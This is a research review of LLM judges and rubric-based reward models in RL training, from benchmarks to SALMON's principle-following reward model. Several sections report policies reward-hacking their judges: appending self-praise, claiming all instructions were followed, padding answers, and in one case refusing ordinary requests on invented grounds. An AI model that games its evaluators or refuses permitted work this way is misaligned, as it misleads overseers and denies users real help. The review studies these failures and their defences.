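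*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a top accuracy of 75.9% on pairs in which one response meets a user's personal rubric and the other deliberately avoids it. By default, the models don't see the user's profile, because adding it raw to the input made standard reward models less accurate. The 75.9% therefore measures how often a user's wishes coincide with general quality, rather than how well a model follows a written criterion. RABench, from *RewardAnything* (2025), and PrincipleBench, from *RLBFF* (2025), were released with new reward models and do state the criterion in the input. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tests judges that read images, using pairs that people labeled under several criteria, which can conflict. Hong and colleagues replace the written criterion with examples and flip the labels on some of them.

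For prompted judges, the closest modern equivalent of the negative criterion is a test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026). The test used medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and a language model reversed the meaning of each criterion. The conversation and the response stayed the same, so a judge's verdict should have changed from "met" to "not met", or vice versa. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases when the response came from Gemma and in 32.2% when it came from Llama.

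These figures may not reflect a problem specific to written criteria, because the same judge did little better when the response changed and the criterion stayed fixed. Given one response written to satisfy the criterion and another written to violate it, the judge gave the expected pair of opposite verdicts only 37.7% of the time. Some of the failures may be due to errors by the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the reversed criteria and the responses, although Bagaria and colleagues checked its work by hand. The judge is also a small model from 2024, so the result is better evidence about small judges than about current ones.

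More recent judges do better, at least on safety. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, by changing a written safety policy from strict to lenient and counting how many verdicts change. Depending on the judge, 32% to 71% did, and at least 99% of those changes went in the right direction, from unsafe to safe. But moving an exception elsewhere in the policy, with no change in meaning, also changed 6% to 9% of verdicts.

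## Prompted judges used as the training reward

In the tests with reversed criteria, the larger prompted judges mostly followed the criterion without any reward training. A developer can therefore skip the reward model, write a rubric for each prompt and have a general model grade the policy's responses against it. This method suits open-ended questions in fields such as medicine, where no program can check the answer.

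A judge with a rubric can fail in three ways. It can misread a criterion, for example by giving credit for a warning that the response only hints at. It can apply a criterion inconsistently, accepting a response on one run and rejecting it on the next. Or it can apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something important, such as a penalty for false statements. A better judge misreads less, and averaging several verdicts reduces inconsistency, but neither fixes an omission in the rubric.

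### Turning verdicts into one reward

HealthBench is a test of 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own rubric written by doctors. *OPD Before RL* (2026) quotes part of the rubric for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A response gains 9 points for explaining how to relieve the strain and improve posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 for not advising the user to seek professional help if headaches, weakness or numbness develop. The score is the response's total points divided by the sum of the positive points available. On these three criteria alone, a response that gives only the posture advice scores (9 − 5)/15 = 0.27.

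Training usually relies on the same kind of sum. Let sᵢ be 1 if the judge finds criterion i met and 0 if not, and let wᵢ be its weight. When all the weights are positive, the reward is

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose a user reports chest pain, and the rubric has three criteria.

| Response | Says to call an ambulance (5) | Lists possible causes (3) | Suggests questions for a doctor (2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
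| A | Yes | No | No | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | 5/10 = 0.5 |

Only response A helps someone who is having a heart attack, but GRPO reinforces both responses equally. Giving the ambulance criterion more weight would give A a higher score. In a rubric with thirty criteria, though, enough minor criteria can still add up to the same weight.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from exam scoring. They give each criterion a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good responses from bad ones. A response of quality z passes a criterion with probability Φ(a(z − b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the criterion. The reward is the value of z that best fits the full set of verdicts, given a prior that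 favours average quality, so two responses with equal points can get different rewards.

Policies trained this way satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria than policies trained on the sum, averaged over four datasets. The gain is small, and each condition had only one training run. The method also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which is doubtful when they conflict. Because it ignores the rubric's points, nothing in the method ensures that A ranks above B. It estimates how informative a verdict is about general quality, not how much harm follows when a response fails the criterion.

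Another option is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single score. Researchers call this implicit aggregation, and the weighted sum explicit aggregation. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares the two in training a medical model. After 200 steps, the model trained on the weighted sum scored higher on HealthBench's hard subset, 56.2 against 50.5, before any adjustment for length. But its answers were also about twice as long as those of the model trained on a single score, so some of the gain may come from length.

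### How well judges check stated requirements

All of this depends on the verdicts being right. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu et al., 2026) tested 22 judges and reward models on whether they can tell if a response follows its instructions. The benchmark has 842 instructions, each with a checklist of about five constraints, and 6,011 responses from 16 language models. All the responses to one instruction come from the same model, so differences in writing quality offer few clues to which ones follow it. Human annotators checked most responses against each constraint, and scripts checked the rest.

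Wen and colleagues count one response as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more, so they don't have to decide which constraint matters most. They measure how well a judge's ranking matches these preferences with a Kendall correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A judge either checks each constraint on the checklist or compares whole responses without it. The last column below is an F1 score for finding violated constraints. It is high only if the judge catches most violations and raises few false alarms.

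| Judge | Ranking with checklist | Ranking without checklist | Finding violations (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.755 | – | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | – | 0.681 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 | 0.628 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.531 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 0.496 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.238 | 0.054 | 0.335 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | – | 0.133 | – |

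The Skywork model was the best of eight dedicated reward models. None of the eight saw the checklist, so the fair comparison is with the judges' scores in the middle column, where the stronger judges still beat them easily.

Judges are much better at confirming that a response met a constraint than at noticing a violation. Gemini-3-Pro's F1 is 0.909 on constraints that responses followed and 0.681 on those they violated. Small judges barely check the constraints. Qwen-3-8B scores 0.848 on followed constraints, but because 74.6% of the constraints were followed, a judge that marked all of them as followed would score about 0.85. Missed violations are the worst kind of error for training because they reward the policy for something it didn't do.

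Judges had the most trouble with constraints on style and on fitting a situation, and the least with numbers and formats. They also did worse when the responses came from stronger models. Reasoning helped. When Wen and colleagues switched off GLM-4.6's thinking mode, its correlation with the checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284. A majority vote over five runs raised GLM-4.6's correlation to 0.484, so part of its error was random. The same vote raised Qwen-3-32B's correlation only from 0.285 to 0.296. These are no longer the best models available. Newer judges probably do better, but the policies they grade have probably improved too.

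### Repeating the same judgment

A judge's inconsistency is easy to miss because random errors cancel in an average. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison, both times at temperature zero, the setting meant to make output repeatable. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed between win, loss and tie on 21.2% of the prompts. Most of the changes were on close calls. When the judge had called a tie, the outcome changed 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% when it had a strong preference.

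Yorke also replaced the usual criteria with ones that put accuracy first. This changed 26.9% of outcomes, but the reruns changed 20.2% on average, a difference of only 6.7 percentage points. Without a rerun for comparison, the new criteria would seem to have about four times their actual effect.

GPT-4.1's verdicts were far more repeatable when it was asked for them without reasoning. Only 2% to 7% of outcomes changed on a rerun, but the share of ties also rose, from 18.5% to 43.5% under the usual criteria. A judge that often calls a tie is consistent but gives a policy little to learn from. Repeatable scores can also be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, found that judges gave precise scores that erred in a direction specific to each judge. Averaging more runs of one judge does not remove this bias.

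A judge that always accepts the same kind of bad answer is a more serious problem for training than one that makes random errors, because it consistently pushes the policy toward that kind of answer. Random errors slow learning, but they have no consistent direction.

### What a judge notices and what it counts

Two judges can read the same criteria correctly and still disagree about which response is better, because they weigh the criteria differently. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, call the reading stage perception and the weighing stage prioritization. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and had 21 judges pick an overall winner for each pair. Separately, each judge compared the two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. Asking about every attribute with the responses in both orders took 182.7 million calls.

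When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. On one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over the winner. All 19 found plan B more specific, and the 18 with a consistent view on insight all found plan A more insightful.

The 85.9% somewhat overstates agreement because it leaves out two judges with severe position bias and every comparison where a judge changed its answer when the order of the responses changed. Judges mostly agreed on style, but agreement was much lower on some of the attributes that matter most, at 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy.

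Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute counted for each judge, by fitting

P(A wins) = σ(b + w·d),

where d lists the judge's attribute comparisons, w holds the weights and b is a constant. As a simplified example, suppose A is more insightful, B is more specific, and nothing else differs. A judge with a weight of 1.0 on insight and 0.4 on specificity picks A with probability σ(0.6) = 65%. Swapping the weights lowers that to 35%, though the judge notices exactly the same things. The real weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

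The weights a judge gives to different attributes are also easy to change without fine-tuning the judge. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights from the labels in each dataset. Average agreement with labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain comes from RM-Bench, whose deliberate style differences make the labels easy to predict. The average gain on the other 16 datasets was 4.0 points. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges tested, but with all the labels, fine-tuning did better on three of them.

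Cao and colleagues took the six most important attributes for each dataset and either put them in the prompt as a rubric or reweighted the judge's comparisons on them. For Qwen3.5-4B, agreement was 63.8% with neither method, 66.8% with the rubric and 68.6% with reweighting. For Qwen3.5-27B, both methods reached 73.3%. The rubric improved the smaller model's verdicts but moved its fitted weights slightly further from the target.

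If a rubric lists criteria without weights, the judge determines how much each one counts. A weighted sum of separate criterion scores avoids this because the weights are applied outside the judge, whereas asking for a single score leaves the weighting to the judge.

### How training finds the errors

A policy in training repeats whatever earned a reward, including responses the judge rewarded by mistake. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that was not used in training graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

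Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the three-member panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of each. Every 25 steps during training, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

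Some criteria flip from unmet to met by chance, so the starting level of 39% is not all reward hacking. The rise is better evidence of hacking, though the share could also grow because real improvements run out. The rewards show that hacking did occur, because GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still near its best at the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini at about the same rate, which also rose during training.

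Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by what went wrong:

- 36.0% had several parts, and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the response never stated.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls the same problem "vacuous credit" and proposes scoring that accounts for the evidence in the response. Splitting multi-part criteria would presumably help too.

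A fixed test can understate the difference between the two judges. Measured against human experts' judgments in medicine, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini 76.3 on the average of F1 for passes and F1 for failures. Yet the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini got worse.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) explain why accuracy alone is a poor guide. A policy can learn an exploit only if it produces the exploit and the judge accepts it. Before training with judges that check maths answers against a reference, they took 14 kinds of empty answer and multiplied the rate at which the policy produced each one by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation took hold, the first exploit was the one with the highest product. The exploit that the judge accepted most often came first in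 only 6.

The policy learned to exploit the judge only on hard prompts because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If one response in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is 2.65. If six of the eight earn the reward, each has an advantage of only 0.58. On a hard prompt, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded response in its group, so it is reinforced more strongly. Lyu and colleagues had to add the empty answers to the policy's earlier training data because the policy almost never produced them on its own. Their result predicts which loophole a policy will find first, but not how often policies find loopholes in practice.

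### Judges that reason, and policies that fool them

If stronger judges are harder to exploit, judges that reason longer might be too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at Yale and Meta, tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the "gold" judge, treating its scores from 0 to 9 as the truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores, some by scoring directly and others by reasoning first, and then trained three policies using the smaller judges' scores as the reward.

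Every policy trained with a judge without reasoning ended with close to the highest possible score from that judge, while its score from the gold judge was falling. A larger judge only delayed the fall. Rubrics written by the gold judge didn't prevent it either, although they raised a trained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 (out of 100).

Policies trained with reasoning judges scored very highly with the gold judge. The difference didn't show up in the fixed test, where an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3, slightly below the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics. During training, it mattered that the reasoning judges learned from the gold judge's own reasoning, since policies still hacked those that had learned only from its scores. The length of the reasoning also mattered. Hacking was more severe with a judge that wrote 43 tokens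 on average than with one that wrote 200, and neither did as well as the judge that wrote about 980.

Liu and colleagues then read the responses and found that one policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests on invented grounds and to add text vouching for its own answer. It did this in all of the more than 100 responses they checked. They rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to warn against this strategy, but this didn't stop it from working. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the policy beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

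The reasoning judges had therefore done what they were built to do, which was to train the policy to score well with the gold judge, but the gold judge's scores were wrong. This also weakens the reassuring half of the Scale study, because the gold judge here is the same model as Scale's strong judge. Scale's runs ended before step 500, while the Yale and Meta policies' scores rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000 and then rose sharply. Steps aren't equivalent across the two set-ups, and a judge that checks separate criteria may be harder to fool than one that gives a single score. Even so, the Scale result may only show that fooling GPT-OSS-120B takes more training than Scale's runs included.

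Comparing responses in pairs made training about six times slower and produced a policy that was even better at fooling GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on adversarial responses, updating prompts and rubrics during training, and combining several judges, but did not test these remedies.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Even a judge that never misread a criterion would reward only what the rubric lists. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the three panel models compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

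On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's score rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. Its responses became 2.8 times as long. The rubrics made this likely, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something and only 8.6% depended on it being correct or leaving something out. A rubric can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every false or irrelevant thing it should avoid.

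However, the "rubric-free" judges did have criteria. Their prompt listed five qualities, including conciseness, and instructed them to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The result therefore shows a conflict between two standards, and one has to agree that the general standard is better, though a loss in factual correctness is hard to defend under any standard. The evidence also comes from language models, with one training run per configuration.

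*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a better measure, a set of criteria that doctors wrote for HealthBench and that the policy never trained on. They cover whether the response makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum, its score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics (coverage) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the doctors' criteria (appropriateness) fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria.

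Editing the untrained model's answers to name a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9.

### Changing how the criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up scores for separate criteria, rather than to the criteria themselves. Its proposed method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the response makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

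The chest-pain rubric shows how grouping changes the incentive. Suppose all three criteria are in one group, and the policy lists causes 90% of the time, suggests questions 90% of the time and mentions the ambulance 20% of the time, independently. Raising the ambulance rate by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 to the expected reward. Raising the rate for causes by the same amount adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. Under the weighted sum, the gains are 0.05 and 0.03. Grouping therefore makes the ambulance improvement 4.5 times as valuable as the causes improvement, instead of 1.7 times. The drawback is that responses A and B now both score 0. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the criteria in a single group, about two thirds of GRPO's groups of sampled responses had identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them.

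| Training reward (Qwen3-4B, medicine) | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Every change to how the criteria were combined helped, but shorter answers and new weights made almost no difference. In medicine, asking the judge for a single score worked as well as ProRubric without any grouping, probably because the judge can apply standards missing from the rubric. However, the user loses control over the weights. In science, a single score recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

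No version regained the untrained model's appropriateness score of 54.1. ProRubric recovers 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, and its answers are still about three times as long as the untrained model's, because points still add up across groups. Fine-tuning the model on sample answers from the same dataset, with no reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3. Summing points is therefore one cause of the damage, but most of the loss remains without it. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that the rubrics omit too much, could account for much of the rest.

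The damage also depends on the subject. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The medical figure differs slightly from the table because it comes from a smaller set of prompts. Removing the rubric does not give a neutral verdict either, because the result depends on the judge. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2%. A language model applied the doctors' criteria, so no doctor in the study directly judged the trained policy's answers.

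Other remedies change the rubric or decide when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random share of the criteria at each step so that a policy can't rely on one template. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to test whether a detector can identify when a policy exploits them.

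Mahmoud and colleagues offer a stopping rule that needs no second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. The drop shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the weak judge's scores gave no sign that training should stop. Because the panel graded with the rubric, this rule can show when a policy has started to exploit the judge's errors, but it can't detect what the rubric omits.

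## SALMON: a reward model trained on principles and their negations

A developer who spots an exploit partway through training can add a line to a prompted judge's rubric and continue, but an ordinary reward model usually has to be retrained on fresh comparisons. Meta had done this every week over five rounds for its Llama 2 chat models. To avoid that work, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, trained a scalar reward model to follow whatever list of principles (their word for criteria) it was given as part of its input. They called it a principle-following or instructable reward model, and the 2024 ICLR version of the paper uses "instructable" in its title. The models involved are long obsolete, but the training method is still one of the simplest ways to make a reward model depend on written instructions.

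### Principles in the labels but not in the input

Anthropic had already used written principles to train a reward model in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Researchers wrote 16 principles about harmlessness. For each pair of responses, they drew one principle at random and asked a language model which response fitted it better. They used the probabilities the model gave to the two answers as the label. They produced 182,831 comparisons this way and added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

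The researchers then trained the reward model in the usual way, on the prompt, the two responses and the label, but left out the principle behind the label. The model therefore blends all 16 principles, and a user can't ask it to apply just one. This is the hidden-context problem again, except that here the researchers knew the context and discarded it. They mixed the principles because drawing them at random made the reward model more robust than using the same one throughout.

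A change to the principles behind Anthropic's reward model can affect the policy only through new labels and a new reward model. Policies trained for too long against the original reward model became too harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and behaviour seemed to improve. A follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), again trained a separate reward model to discourage particular traits. In SALMON, the principles stay in the reward model's input, so an edit takes effect with the next response the model scores.

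### A model that labels its own responses

Sun and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B, a base model with no training as an assistant. They trained it to be an assistant with a method from their earlier paper, *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). They gave the base model a prompt with 17 rules and six example conversations, had it write answers in that style, and then trained it on those answers.

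The resulting assistant wrote two responses to each of about 9,800 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. It then compared the two responses under each of ten principles, including conciseness, honesty, ethics, specificity and creativity. For principle k, the gap between responses A and B is

gₖ = log P(picks A) − log P(picks B),

so a positive gap favours A. The assistant made every comparison in both orders, and Sun and colleagues averaged the two gaps. Suppose A leads on conciseness by 2.0 when it comes first and by 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 1.2, and the position was worth 0.8 to whichever response came first. If the position always adds the same amount, averaging removes it completely.

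### Flipping the label

Each of the ten principles also has a negative version. To make a training example, Sun and colleagues drew a random subset of the principles and replaced some of them with their negatives. Negating a principle reverses the sign of its gap. Only the principle with the largest gap, in either direction, determines which response is labeled better.

| Principle | Gap, all as written | Gap, ethics negated |
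|---|---|---|
| Concise | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Ethical | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Specific | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Better response | B | A |

Both columns describe the same two responses to the same prompt. The reward model's input differs only in the wording of one principle, so the two examples form a preference reversal that requires no new responses. Negating conciseness instead would leave the label at B, since its gap of −1.2 would still be smaller in magnitude than the gap of −2.0 on ethics.

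SALMON trains the reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss and adds the list of principles to the model's input. The balance between positive and negative principles matters, as in a reversal test, because ignoring negation barely increases the loss if few of the principles are negative.

The labels are cruder than the table suggests. Under the negative version of the conciseness principle, the response "should circumvent directly addressing the task", which describes evasion rather than wordiness. SALMON reversed the assistant's preference for the shorter response instead of having it compare the responses under that wording, so a long, direct answer could win under a principle that requires an evasive one.

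The largest-gap rule also conflicts with the reward model's prompt, under which a good response should meet all of the listed criteria. If A led by 1.9 on both conciseness and specificity, B would still win because it leads by 2.0 on ethics. The rule gives the most influence to the principles that produce the most extreme probabilities, which may not be the most important ones.

### New prohibitions during training

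For reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which predates GRPO and relies on a critic. They wrote a new list of 14 principles, drew three for each prompt and put them in the reward model's input. Five repeat principles from the reward model's training word for word. Others are new, such as protecting privacy, using vivid language and following numerical requirements exactly.

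If all 14 principles are equally likely to be selected, each appears for only 3/14, or 21%, of prompts. A policy that reveals someone's personal details would therefore usually get a score that does not depend on the privacy principle. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that random selection does not account for what a prompt needs, and suggest choosing principles to suit the task. *Rubric Dropout* later used random selection as a defence against reward hacking that needs no extra negative criteria.

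The policy did find exploits. Sun and colleagues read its outputs and identified three habits that raised its score without improving its answers:

- It gave vague, high-level advice instead of a concrete solution.
- It praised its own response at the end.
- It taught the user more than the question called for.

Sun and colleagues wrote a prohibition against each habit, such as "The AI should avoid commenting its own response," and added these to the sampled principles. This required no new comparisons and no retraining of the reward model. They credit the negated principles with teaching the reward model to understand prohibitions, which is plausible, but they give no results for a reward model trained without negations.

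### Accuracy under different principles

Sun and colleagues also tested the reward model directly on Anthropic's human comparisons, one set labelled for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They made an adversarial version of the helpfulness set by adding a few sentences of self-praise, beginning "This response perfectly engages with the instruction." They presumably attached the praise to the worse response in each pair, because most scorers did far worse than chance on this version.

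| Scorer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness with self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMON reward model before training on principles | 71.8% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| SALMON, helpful principles | 72.1% | 64.1% | 17.3% |
| SALMON, safety principles | 59.2% | 71.2% | 15.0% |
| SALMON, prohibitions | 69.8% | 66.9% | 89.8% |
| Assistant as judge, asked for the more helpful answer | 68.4% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
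| Assistant as judge, asked for the more harmless answer | 67.2% | 54.3% | 19.1% |
| Meta's helpfulness reward model | 72.0% | 71.0% | – |
| Meta's safety reward model | 55.4% | 74.7% | – |

The principles clearly change what the reward model prefers. Replacing helpful principles with safety principles lowers its accuracy on helpfulness by 12.9 points and raises its accuracy on harmlessness by 7.1. Meta needed two reward models to get a similar contrast. But the SALMON model scored above 70% on both sets before it had seen any principles, and the principles that matched each set improved its score by less than a point. Most of the evidence that it follows principles is its lower accuracy on the set they don't match. This is fair evidence, because a model that follows safety principles should not be predicting which answer people found more helpful.

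The earlier scores also show that much of the accuracy came from human preference data. Before training on principles, the reward model was trained on 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, the same source as the tests. This probably explains how it reached 71.2% on harmlessness when the assistant that supplied its synthetic labels reached only 54.3%. It also makes the paper's main comparison table misleading, since the table lists SALMON as using no human preference annotations. Sun and colleagues collected none themselves, but the method they tested relied on Anthropic's.

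Surprisingly, training on principles made the reward model much easier to fool with self-praise, and its accuracy fell from 56.3% to between 15% and 17%. The reason may be word matching, since the added sentences call the response helpful, natural, accurate, safe and specific, which are the qualities listed in the principles. The reward model may also have learned this weakness from the assistant's labels, since self-praise also fooled the assistant when it acted as the judge.

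With the prohibitions in its input, the reward model judged 89.8% of the pairs correctly. It did 20 points worse on the same pairs without the praise, so the praise must have been helping it. If the praise is always in the worse response, a scorer can get every pair right by penalising praise and ignoring everything else. The 89.8% therefore measures how well the model follows the prohibitions, not how well it judges helpfulness. It is strong evidence that the model follows them, since replacing the helpful principles with prohibitions changed the verdict on at least 72.5% of the pairs with no change to the weights.

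### Dromedary-2

This training produced a policy called Dromedary-2. It scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10. Llama-2-Chat-70B, which Meta trained from the same base model with more than 1.4 million human preference annotations, scored 6.9. ChatGPT scored 7.9 and GPT-4 scored 9.0.

Dromedary-2 had already scored 6.9 before any reinforcement learning. The self-written training answers were enough to match Meta's model, so the instructable reward model accounts for at most the last half point. Some of that gain may come from a length bonus, which Sun and colleagues added to the reward because the assistant sometimes failed to recognise the more helpful response when labelling. The bonus was worth up to 5 points for a response of 1,024 tokens. On general questions, 500 extra tokens earned 2.4 points, a lead that corresponds to 92% confidence that one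 response is better under the Bradley–Terry formula. They justified the bonus by noting that users and well-trained models prefer longer answers, and a GPT-4 grader may share that preference. The results don't separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of the principles.

Other tests gave mixed results. Reinforcement learning raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 89% to 98%. The share that were both truthful and informative rose from 75% to 84%. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, Dromedary-2 won 88.3% of the time and Llama-2-Chat won 92.7%. Sun and colleagues left human evaluation for later work.

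A more direct test of control used the same reward model to train the base model for 20 to 50 steps with each of three sets of principles, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each set raised accuracy by two or three points on multiple-choice questions about the quality it targeted. The harmlessness set also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 90% to 86%. These effects are in the intended direction but small.

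In one hand-picked example, Sun and colleagues had the assistant write 64 answers to a request for a hacking forum on the dark web, and the reward model picked the best answer under each of three sets of principles. Under the helpful principles, it picked a warning followed by legitimate places to learn about security. Under the harmlessness principles, it picked a short refusal. In another example, an apology to a customer about a late order, the three sets led to almost interchangeable emails.

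### Unseen principles

There are only ten principles, and all of them describe general qualities of a good answer. None resembles the specific demands in Pitis and colleagues' RPR data, such as covering the economic impact of pineapple on pizza. The later list of 14 is no stricter test, because the added principles are also general and Sun and colleagues did not measure how well the reward model applied each one.

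*RewardAnything* makes this criticism, noting that nobody had systematically tested SALMON's reward model on diverse, unfamiliar principles. It adds that outsiders could not easily do so, because the release included Dromedary-2 but not the reward model's weights or synthetic training data. It also argues that supervised training of a reward model generalises less well than training it with reinforcement learning.

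The missing test would have been informative because SALMON's training included principles that call for bad qualities, which the training of Pitis and colleagues' CARM lacked. CARM was trained on reversals between two good qualities and only partly learned to prefer poor responses. Training on both kinds of reversal might produce a scalar model that follows either kind of instruction, but the published results don't show whether it would.

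### What became of the approach

Developers still write prohibitions against exploits, though now mostly for judges with rubrics. The exploits have changed little. In the early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), policies added lines such as "all instructions are followed" to win credit from a model that checked responses against rubrics. The remedy included adding two criteria to every rubric, one of which requires the response to be free of oddities such as long self-evaluations. *AdvancedIF* reports that the remedy solved the problem in its experiments.

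A year later, *OPD Before RL* found policies claiming to be correct. It had a judge regrade the suspicious responses, with instructions to give no credit for such claims and to quote the text that supports each verdict. Requiring a quotation is a broader defence than banning self-praise, because it also covers empty claims no one has thought to prohibit.

The weakest part of SALMON's procedure was that a person had to read the outputs and notice each exploit. Sun and colleagues suggested automating this, and later systems have done so. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), DR Tulu writes new negative rules throughout training as it detects new forms of hacking. *CARE* (2026) says the system should rewrite a criterion that has a loophole, and add one if no criterion covers the new behaviour. SALMON's prohibitions were all additions. Automation shortens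 the delay between an exploit and its prohibition, but the policy still gains reward from the exploit until something detects it.

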